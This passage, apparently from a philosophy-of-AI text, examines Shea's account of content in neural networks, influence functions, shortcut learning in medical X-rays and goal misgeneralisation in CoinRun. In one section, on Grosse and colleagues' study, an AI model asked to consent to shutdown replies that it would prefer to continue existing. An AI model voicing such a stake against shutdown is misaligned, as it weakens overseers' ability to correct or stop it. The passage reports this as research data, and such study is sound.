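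Shea also thinks that theories meant to avoid relying on the trainers' intentions tend to rely on them anyway. On Fodor's theory of content, for example, a state can respond to many things but represents only the one on which its other responses depend. An output unit for dogs might also respond to wolves. It would not respond to wolves if it did not respond to dogs, but it could respond to dogs without responding to wolves. Shea replies that in a trained network this dependence exists only because somebody trained the unit on dogs. He suggests that evolution could take the trainer's place in the case of animals.

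This matters little for labelled photographs but more for language models. In next-word training, the correct answer is the word that followed in the training text, even if the sentence was false. But people who ask the trained model a question usually want a true answer. The model's embedded function therefore depends on whether we judge it as a predictor of text or as a source of facts, and the model can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Shea's account can explain success by either standard, but doesn't determine which one to use.

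### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of himself. This "Swampman" would behave just as Davidson did, but nothing in his past would connect his thoughts with the things they seemed to be about. Similarly, suppose a computer fault fills a file with 18,629 numbers that happen to match NETtalk's trained weights. This copy would give the same output as the original for every input. But if the original's clusters represent vowels because of how they developed, the copy's clusters don't represent anything.

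Shea agrees that only a network's present state affects what it does next. He replies that content serves to explain projection, and projection is a relation to training samples. The copy had no training samples, so there is no projection to explain. One could still use any inputs that the copy handles correctly to find clusters, and label the clusters "vowel" and "consonant", but there would be less reason to regard the labels as genuine content.

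History also helps determine which embedded function a system has. Swampman would perform different functions in different surroundings, much as a chess computer could be used for military strategy if somebody connected its inputs and outputs to a battlefield. Shea points out that people who imagine Swampman in familiar surroundings choose those surroundings because Davidson lived there, so they are already relying on history.

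This reply is consistent, but it depends on defining projection as a relation to training. The copy of NETtalk would still pronounce the dictionary as well as the original, and describing what the words it gets right have in common would still involve vowels and consonants. In a more ordinary case, an engineer could set the weights of Mitchell and Bowers' convolutional network by hand, making the connection between matching positions strong and the others zero, and it would copy numbers without any training samples. Training explains how a network acquired a suitable structure, but to explain why the structure works on a given input, we need to know about the structure and the input, not how the network was trained.

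Knowing a network's training history is still useful as evidence. As Shea notes, without it we would have no reason to expect a list of weights to do anything interesting.

### "Grue" and the properties that training samples share

The training samples in a cluster share countless properties, including some that no one would normally consider. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with the invented word "grue". On one common reading, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the incompatible prediction that they will be blue.

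Shea's rule has this problem. Suppose one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones. All the samples in the first cluster are also "red or green", and none in the second are. So far, the rule gives no reason to choose "red" over "red or green" as the first cluster's content. Yet a green item in that cluster would be a mistake if the content is "red", but not if it is "red or green". For NETtalk, one could define a "vonsonant" as a vowel in a training word or a consonant in any other word. Every sample in the vowel cluster is a vonsonant, and no sample in the consonant cluster is.

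Shea excludes such properties because they don't figure in causal laws or in laws about what things are made of. He doesn't try to explain what makes a property natural enough to figure in these laws, which he considers a general problem in metaphysics that his theory need not solve. One possible answer he cites is Millikan's account of why some categories support predictions. If one cat likes fish, we can reasonably expect others to, because cats have a common origin. Samples of a chemical element resemble each other because of their inner nature, and printed copies of Magna Carta because they all go back to the same original. The Magna Carta case is relevant to NETtalk because English spellings and pronunciations also persist because people copy them from one another, and they are regular enough to learn from even though they don't figure in any law of physics.

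Shea can reasonably leave the metaphysics to others, but a list of natural properties shows only which contents a theorist may assign, not how the network will treat new inputs. Networks tend to learn simple functions, which leads them away from many strange ones. But what is simple for a network need not match what is natural in the world, as Marcus's copying task showed. Projection succeeds when the two match closely enough, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

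### Explaining the network without content

In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), Shea accepts that a complete causal description of a system need not mention content. It can describe how inputs change the system's internal states, how these states affect one another, and how outputs follow. In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field asked what content adds if laws about internal states can already predict a person's behaviour. Tonneau, reviewing a book by William Ramsey, likewise reports that explaining how a system functions never strictly requires representations, since one can describe its functioning in purely physical terms.

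Shea replies that content explains how the system is connected to its surroundings, which a description of its interior leaves out. Content also lets a single explanation cover networks with quite different weights, such as the three versions of NETtalk. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such regularities real patterns, which one can miss by looking only at the mechanism. This is a good reason for a more general description, but it doesn't show that the description has to be in terms of representation.

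Some philosophers have taken neural networks as evidence that the mind contains nothing like ordinary beliefs, partly because a single hidden unit often responds to items with no familiar property in common. If each unit represented whatever its items shared, networks would represent very strange things. Shea answers that clusters, unlike units, tend to correspond to familiar categories such as vowels and nouns. He concedes that critics could attribute this to the method, because researchers looked mainly for categories they already knew. This concern is serious because Paulo and Belrose found that most features from one sparse autoencoder had no match in another. It affects claims about exactly what a network represents more than the claim that properties of things in the world explain its success.

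Daniel Haybron, whom Shea cites, argued that knowing a network's input-output function is not enough to know what its hidden layer represents. Shea agrees and therefore also requires evidence about where new items fall in the hidden layer and why.

Egan's *How to think about mental content* offers an alternative that keeps much of Shea's explanation. Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. A state's mathematical content concerns its role in the function the system computes, for example as one of two numbers being added. Its cognitive content concerns the system's surroundings, for example that a letter is a vowel. Egan holds that the mathematical function explains the system's capacity, and that theorists add cognitive content as a gloss to connect the computation with the task that interests them.

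On Egan's view, NETtalk would be computing a particular function from 203 numbers to 26, which usually gives correct pronunciations in a world with English spelling. Facts about vowels would still be part of the explanation, but they would describe the world in which the network operates, not the content of its hidden states. The projection argument therefore doesn't refute Egan, because her account can include the same distal properties.

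A device that Shea invented for another purpose complicates both views. Suppose it receives one group of 2 shapes with a total area of 10 and another of 3 shapes with a total area of 6. It cuts each shape in the first group into 3 pieces and each shape in the second into 2, which gives 6 pieces from each group. It then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each group, producing 6 shapes with a total area of 16. The device has multiplied 2 by 3 if one counts shapes, and added 10 and 6 if one measures area.

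A printer could use the device to add up the ink for two patterns, and a teacher could use it to demonstrate multiplication. Shea concludes that the device's surroundings partly determine which internal states carry content. Boundaries between shapes matter only for multiplication, and differences in area matter only for addition. This is awkward for Egan if she wants the mathematical function to explain the capacity before anyone considers the surroundings, because the mechanism fits both functions equally well. But she could reply that the device computes both, and that which one matters depends on the user's interests.

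Shea also argues that content is more than a gloss because it predicts how errors spread. Suppose a system first represents the colour and motion of small patches of a surface, then combines these to represent how the whole surface moves. If activity flows only forwards, a mistake about a patch can cause a mistake about the surface, but not the reverse. Someone who knows the mechanism could predict the same changes in activation without mentioning content. Mentioning content lets us say what the resulting mistakes will be about, which is useful, but Egan would expect a good gloss to do this too.

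### Resemblance as the source of content

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argue that a network's states get their content by resembling the structure of what they represent. Distances between symbols on a map correspond to distances between places, and relations between points in a network's state space may likewise mirror relations between things. In NETtalk's hidden layer, for example, similar sounds formed neighbouring groups. An advantage is that the arrangement of the points depends only on the network's present state, so the accidental copy of NETtalk would resemble the sounds of English as well as the original does.

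Resemblance alone is too weak a requirement, however, because, as Shea points out, one can almost always find some correspondence between a system's states and the things one wants it to represent. Supporters of the approach often add that the system must use the correspondence, as a mountaineer uses a map to choose a route. The explanation then still depends on the task, which determines which correspondences are useful.

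Measurements on networks give the approach mixed support. Nava and Wyart found that distances between word vectors partly reproduce a hierarchy of living things, the kind of structure O'Brien and Opie have in mind. Neural collapse is harder to reconcile with the approach, because complete collapse would leave cats no closer to dogs than to trucks in the last hidden layer. Papyan and colleagues' networks still classified most new images correctly as they approached this state. Similarity between classes may matter in earlier layers, but the last hidden layer can classify images without reflecting it.

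### Shea's later account

By 2013 Shea no longer expected a single theory to explain all content. Internal states can be useful because they correlate with something, because their structure matches something, or for other reasons, and different systems may rely on different relations. His later account therefore includes structural resemblance as one possible source of content.

Shea also changed what content is meant to explain. In his later work, content explains why a system succeeds or fails at performing a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably under varied conditions and that some process has stabilised. That process may be evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. A designer's intentions can also supply a task function. Replying to critics, Shea says that it is up to theorists, not cognitive scientists, to decide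 which outputs can count as successes, and that task functions identify these successes in many central cases.

His example is a simple machine that moves along a line and recharges its battery at a fixed position. An internal state r correlates with the machine's position, and another state, t, is set to the position of the charger. The machine computes

δ = t − r

and moves until δ is zero. If the charger is at 10 and the machine is at 4, then δ is 6 and it moves forwards. Suppose a fault makes r too high by 2. The machine then stops at 8, where r is 10, and fails to recharge. The state r misrepresented its position, and this explains the failure.

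If the same machine came into existence by accident, it would at first have no task function, and there would be no fact about whether stopping at 10 or at 8 was a success. It would represent nothing, even though it would behave exactly like a machine that represents something. Once it had stopped at 10 and recharged, reaching that position would have helped it keep running, and stopping elsewhere could count as a failure. An accidental duplicate can thus acquire content soon after it appears, without a long evolutionary history.

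In the later account, it also matters how a network produces its answers. Shea contrasts a system that reaches them through intermediate steps with a look-up table, which may give the same outputs but has no such steps to explain. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea (2021) describes a basic deep network as trained to have many input-output dispositions in parallel. That description doesn't specify how much the dispositions share internal states. When a network succeeds on new inputs, the amount of sharing matters more than the number of dispositions, because an intermediate state can explain success on a new input only if that input activates it too.

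## Tracing a response back to individual training samples

Shea explains a network's correct answers by the properties that new items share with its training samples. In a simpler explanation that uses only the samples, the network answers "dog" because the new photograph resembles certain training photographs labelled "dog". If this were enough, nobody would have to work out what the photographs have in common, or whether anything in the network represents it.

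### Distance in a psychological space

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of this kind in 1987. Suppose an animal learns that one plant is edible. According to Shepard, its tendency to treat another plant as edible falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d between the two:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

With k = 1, the tendency is 37% as strong at a distance of 1 and 14% as strong at a distance of 2. Researchers measure this distance in a "psychological space", where they arrange items as points so that items that get similar responses lie close together. The law describes how responses fall off with distance in that space, but doesn't explain why two items are close in it.

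Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the exponential comes from. The edible plant belongs to some natural kind, which occupies a region of the space, but the animal doesn't know the region's position or size. In one dimension, a region of length s that contains the first plant also contains a plant at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if s is less than d. Longer regions are also more likely to contain the first plant at all, in proportion to s. If p(s) is the probability of each length, then

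g(d) = ∫_d^∞ (s − d) p(s) ds / ∫_0^∞ s p(s) ds

If p(s) = k·e^(−ks), which assumes as little as possible about the lengths beyond their average, the result is exactly e^(−kd). Other reasonable choices give nearly the same result. The law follows from the assumption that things with important properties in common form kinds, so it is not about resemblance alone.

Shepard and Kannappan also compare the step from physical measurements to the psychological space with the step from input units to hidden units in a network. They thought evolution had mostly shaped this step in animals, but their simulation shows that training can change it too. Its 20 input units stand for items along a line, such as tones of rising pitch. They trained the network on ten responses in succession, each correct only for tones 10 to 14, and let backpropagation adjust the weights into the hidden layer. They then trained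 it on a new response to tone 10 alone. This response dropped more sharply at the old boundaries than it would have without the earlier training. Tones 9 and 11 are equally far from tone 10 in pitch, but the network had learned to treat tone 9, which was outside the old range, as less similar.

### The output as a weighted sum over training samples

A kernel machine is a program that answers by resemblance in the most literal way. It stores training samples x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes its output for a new input x as

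y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, each a is a positive or negative weight for one sample, and b is a constant.

Suppose a positive output means "dog", a negative output means "cat", b is 0, and there are three training samples. The new input is a sketch of a dog on white paper. The table gives the sketch's similarity to each sample under two kernels.

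| Training sample | Weight a | K, if shape counts | K, if background counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| dog on a sofa | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cat on a white rug | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With the first kernel, the output is 0.54 + 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.80, so the answer is "dog". With the second, it is 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.72 = −0.54, so the answer is "cat". The samples and their weights are the same in both cases, so whether the answer is correct depends on which properties the kernel uses to measure how similar two pictures are.

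Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that the formula also applies to neural networks. Gradient descent means training in small error-reducing steps, as with NETtalk. Let ∇y(x) be the list of numbers that gives how much the output for x would change with each weight, and let L′ᵢ be the rate at which the error on sample i changes with the output for that sample. One training step with the small step size ε changes the output for a new input x by about

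Δy(x) ≈ −ε · Σᵢ L′ᵢ · [∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)]

The product in brackets is large if the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. In that case, training on sample i also changes the output for x. Adding up this product over all of training gives K(x, xᵢ), which Domingos calls the path kernel. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, and b is the output for x before training.

This result is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos also concedes that the a's and b depend on the new input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the step sizes used in practice introduce significant errors. They derived an exact version for steps of any size, which is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. The sum reduces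 to a single kernel machine if the L′ᵢ stay constant during training. Bell and colleagues show that this holds for classifiers with the usual error function when the outputs are the logarithms of the class probabilities. b is constant only if the network also starts with the same output for every input, which they arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

### Why the similarity needs explaining too

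Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and match new inputs against it, and he doubted that they discover new representations. But the path kernel itself depends on what the network has learned. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, whose activations are h, and let v be the weights from that layer to a single output. The bracketed product for two inputs x and x′ is then

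h(x) · h(x′) + ‖v‖² (x · x′)

The first term compares the hidden activations and the second compares the encodings. If a canary and a robin have separate input units, the second term is zero, so the network treats them as similar only to the extent that their hidden activations are similar. With two hidden units and no starting weight larger than 0.1, the first term is at most 0.02 before training. If training changes the activations to (0.9, 0.8) for the canary and (0.8, 0.9) for the robin, the first term rises to 1.44, and the network treats the two birds as more similar.

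The formula can't explain why a network succeeds on new inputs, because it also applies to networks that fail on them. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on true labels and another on random labels. Both learned by gradient descent, so the outputs of both are sums over training samples, but the network trained on random labels classified new photographs no better than chance.

A network's kernel doesn't have to decline with distance from the training samples, although Shepard's law might suggest that it does. Bell and colleagues plotted the predictions of a three-class classifier and found high confidence in regions far from any training point.

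### Estimating the influence of one sample

Influence functions are a more practical way to connect a response to particular samples. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. They estimate how a trained network's response would change if one training sample had counted for slightly more. Let θ stand for the trained weights, L(z, θ) for the error on sample z, and f(θ) for the response of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. If the sample gets an extra weight of ε, then

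change in f ≈ −ε · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇L, gives the direction in which the sample pushes the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇L by the inverse of H gives the shift in the weights, which is larger in directions where the error curves less. ∇f converts this shift into a change in the response. With N training samples, ε = 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of the sample and ε = −1/N to removing it.

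For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which it outputs for every input, and its error on a training number z is ½(z − θ)². Trained on 1, 2 and 6, it settles on their average, 3. Here H is 1 and ∇L for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated increase from adding a second 6 is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which gives an answer of 4. Retraining on 1, 2, 6 and 6 would actually give 3.75. The estimate is too high because it extends a straight line from the current weights. This error is smaller when each sample is a tiny part of the training set.

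The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, which is usually untrue of large networks. The Hessian is also too big to compute, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore approximates it by treating each layer as independent of the others and, within a layer, treating the activations as independent of the error signals from backpropagation. The study left out the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, and searched only a fraction of the training data.

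These shortcuts change what the result means. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that the estimates often poorly match the effect of removing a sample from a neural network's training set and retraining. They match much better with a more local change, in which the weights adjust to the sample but are penalized for moving far from their trained values or altering the network's outputs for other samples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) likewise found that the estimates predict the effect of a limited amount of further training and become less accurate after that.

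### From shared wording to shared meaning

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and scanned at least 10 million training texts for most of their analyses. In one test, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. One was about a government that had lost its majority. For the largest model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

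A word problem about a girl selling hair clips gave a similar result. For the smallest model, one influential text came from a lawsuit over the clips on a lift, while for the largest, one worked out an average step by step. Grosse and colleagues also translated two of their test exchanges into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that had influenced the original exchanges had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

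In larger models, the influential samples can be perceptually different from the input but share its subject or the kind of reasoning it needs. We would expect this if the models' success depends on distal properties. However, the evidence comes mostly from reading the most influential texts for selected exchanges, and a reader can find a common theme in many pairs of texts. The responses also came from a larger model with additional training, so the influences show which texts made such a response likely in a smaller model, not why the assistant gave it.

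However, a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", a text containing "the first president was George Washington" could help, but one containing "George Washington was the first president" would do little. Both texts state the same fact, so what the model learned from them depended on phrase order as well as content.

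Responses rarely depended on just a few texts. In the model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the exchange. An influence of 1 means that a second copy of the text would multiply the probability of the response by about 2.7. No text had an influence that high in any of the eight exchanges that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model. Famous quotations were the clearest cases of memorisation, because the most influential texts always contained the exact passage.

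### Documents with procedures and documents with facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They gave 40 of each to two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

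| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the missing answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, outside the top 500. The influential documents for slope questions often contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) or a program that applied it. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, although the formatting of the steps caused some of the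 correlation.

Resemblance to a stored answer therefore explains these mathematical responses poorly. The relevant documents use the same method as the question, and that method gives the right answer for numbers that never appeared together in training. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents missing from their sample of the training data, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also did not analyze the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

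### Checking the estimates by removing data

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and training that may not have converged. More fundamentally, they point out that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. However, when Ruis and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-weight model during later training, removing the most influential documents reduced the model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

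Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one small language model on a full set of texts and another on the same set with the sentences that had that property removed. They then took the test items that only the first model got right, since it must have learned to answer these largely from the removed sentences, and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

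For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the right pattern. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while an ordinary search for matching words scored 100%. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links a boy with a masculine pronoun. A model can thus learn a pattern partly from samples that don't contain it.

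For facts, the best figures were 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. With the most consistent method, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. This is compatible with the result of Ruis and colleagues, who counted a success if even one document in 500 contained the answer, but it suggests that factual answers may not come mainly from sentences that state the fact. Removing every sentence that mentioned both things, along with many that mentioned only one, reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Sindlinger and colleagues used far smaller models than Ruis and colleagues did, and trained them from only one random starting point.

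Tracing a response is difficult partly because influence functions consider one sample at a time. If a thousand documents teach the same method, removing any one of them hardly changes the model's answers, though removing them all might. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that such redundancy makes it harder to identify the right samples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) presents evidence that using a single attribution method can give an incomplete picture. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found only a weak relation between a sample's estimated influence and the effect of removing it or giving it more weight, so even a correct list of samples may be of limited practical use.

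Removing a whole group of samples avoids the redundancy problem, but researchers first have to decide which samples belong to the group. Sindlinger and colleagues had to specify a property, such as containing a reflexive, before they could divide their training texts. Explaining a response by its training samples therefore still requires explaining what those samples have in common.

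## When the network has learned a different property from the one intended

Training samples with the same correct answer usually share several properties. If every cow in a training set stands in a field and every camel in a desert, a network can tell them apart by the animal or by the ground. A network that uses the ground will classify new photographs just as systematically as one that uses the animal, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. The ground is then a shortcut, which is a property that the network relies on and that goes with the correct answer in the training samples but not in general.

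### The story of the tank detector

In the tank story that Shea mentions, the photographs with camouflaged tanks were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon. The network learned the difference in light and failed badly on a new batch of photographs. Shea took the story from a 1993 book by the philosopher Andy Clark. He attributes the work to the Stanford Research Institute and supposes the researchers didn't think the failure worth publishing.

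No published report of the experiment is known, and it probably never took place. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network tells the photos apart by the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. One of the earliest printed versions is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, points out that they call the story a "legend" and cite nothing. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

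The story may have begun as a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He said he stood up and pointed out that one picture was obviously sunny and the other cloudy, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. The speaker may have been reporting on work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who in 1964 published a method for finding tanks in aerial photographs, but this link is a guess. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

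*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely standardise the brightness of images, train on altered copies of them, and start from networks already trained on large and varied collections. These practices make a network that detects only brightness unlikely, but they protect less against other shortcuts.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

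In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and still found a serious shortcut. The X-rays came from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested the networks on other patients from the same hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

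A network trained on both hospitals together scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays were positive, than at NIH, where 1.2% were. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of all the images with pneumonia and only 20.1% of those without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image should therefore have an AUC of about

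(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues found that a rule predicting pneumonia solely from which hospital took the X-ray achieved an AUC of 0.861 on their combined test set. That rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. When tested on each hospital separately, the network achieved an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The network could use this rule only if the images contained clues to where they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the network didn't need the token. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them,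 on average.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers put together five sets of patients, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
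| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, but it did no better on patients from Indiana. When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, the scores on the two tests were almost the same. It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the scores in the last column therefore have wide, overlapping margins of error.

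*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a similar fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Researchers had often taken X-rays of COVID patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that identified the collection also indicated the diagnosis. The networks DeGrave and colleagues trained on such data had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same collections, but only about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted text and position markers outside the lungs.

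Testing at another hospital won't expose every shortcut, because some work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, score well everywhere and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts also affect networks that choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a network receives a reward for the results of its actions instead of a correct answer for each input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the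 end.

The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on the way. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it didn't use them for what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from ordinary failures in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting no longer does anything competently. Here "goal" means the outcome the agent's actions bring about when the coin and the end of the level are in different places, and it need not imply that the agent wants anything.

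Every training level rewarded both "go to the coin" and "go to the end", so the rewards could not favour one over the other. In the X-ray case, by contrast, the hospital predicted the diagnosis only imperfectly. In both cases, something other than the designers' intention had to determine which property the network used.

### How informative a property is, and how easy to extract

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two factors that affect which property a network learns. A property's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer in the training samples, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input encoding. They define a "shortcut" as a property that is more available but less predictive than the core property, their term for the one that defines the task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning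 from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut, and that any definition has to compare one property with another.

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set both quantities. Each item belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1, and has two properties with the values z_s (the shortcut) and z_c (the core property). Within a class, each value varies around an average of yμ with a variance of 1. The predictivity ρ is the share of items for which z has the same sign as y, and it depends only on μ:

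ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))

where erf is the error function from statistics. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The input encoding is

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The α's set how strongly each property shows up in the encoding. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it any more informative.

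Hermann and colleagues derived that, in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the property with the larger product αμ has more influence. Suppose that the shape of a bird indicates its class in 90% of the training photographs and the background does so in 85%. If both are equally available, with α = 1, the products are 1.28 for the shape and 1.04 for the background, so the network relies more on the shape. If the background is twice as available as the shape, its product rises to 2.08 and the network relies more on the background. The two products are equal when the background is about 1.24 times as available as the shape.

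A network that followed only the background would classify 85% of new photographs from the same source correctly, compared with 90% for one that followed only the shape. It would therefore be hard to tell from the test score that the network had learned the wrong property. In a region where birds appear equally often on either background, the first network's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the second's would stay at 90%.

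The figure of 1.24 should not be applied to real networks, because the derivation assumes little variation within each class and replaces the formula for ReLU units with a simpler one. In their experiments, Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut up to 64 times as available. As the theory suggests, trained networks preferred the less predictive property when it was available enough, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Networks with linear units were relatively unbiased, and the theory implies that availability alone doesn't bias them towards either property.

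The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values, and an image network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less informative. They then used photographs that combine birds with different backgrounds. As the background became a better guide to the bird in the training set, accuracy fell on test images where the two disagreed, much further than it would have for an ideal statistical classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background or its colour. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how well it predicted the bird, so the improvement is good evidence that availability itself affects what a network learns.

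Availability is related to the preference for simple functions but differs from it. A bird that fills the frame is no simpler to describe than a small one, but the network relies on it more.

### Equal test scores, different properties

The training samples and the network's design do not always determine which property the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new samples from the same source as the training data but behave differently on samples from other sources.

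They illustrate the idea with the early stage of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day and a share γ of the infected recover each day, the number of infections I at first follows

I(t) ≈ I(0) · e^((β − γ)t)

Early data can therefore reveal the difference β − γ but not the two rates themselves. Infections grow by about 20% a day whether β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 or β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic eventually infects about 68% of the population and the second about 94%. More data from the same early weeks would not help determine which pair of rates is correct.

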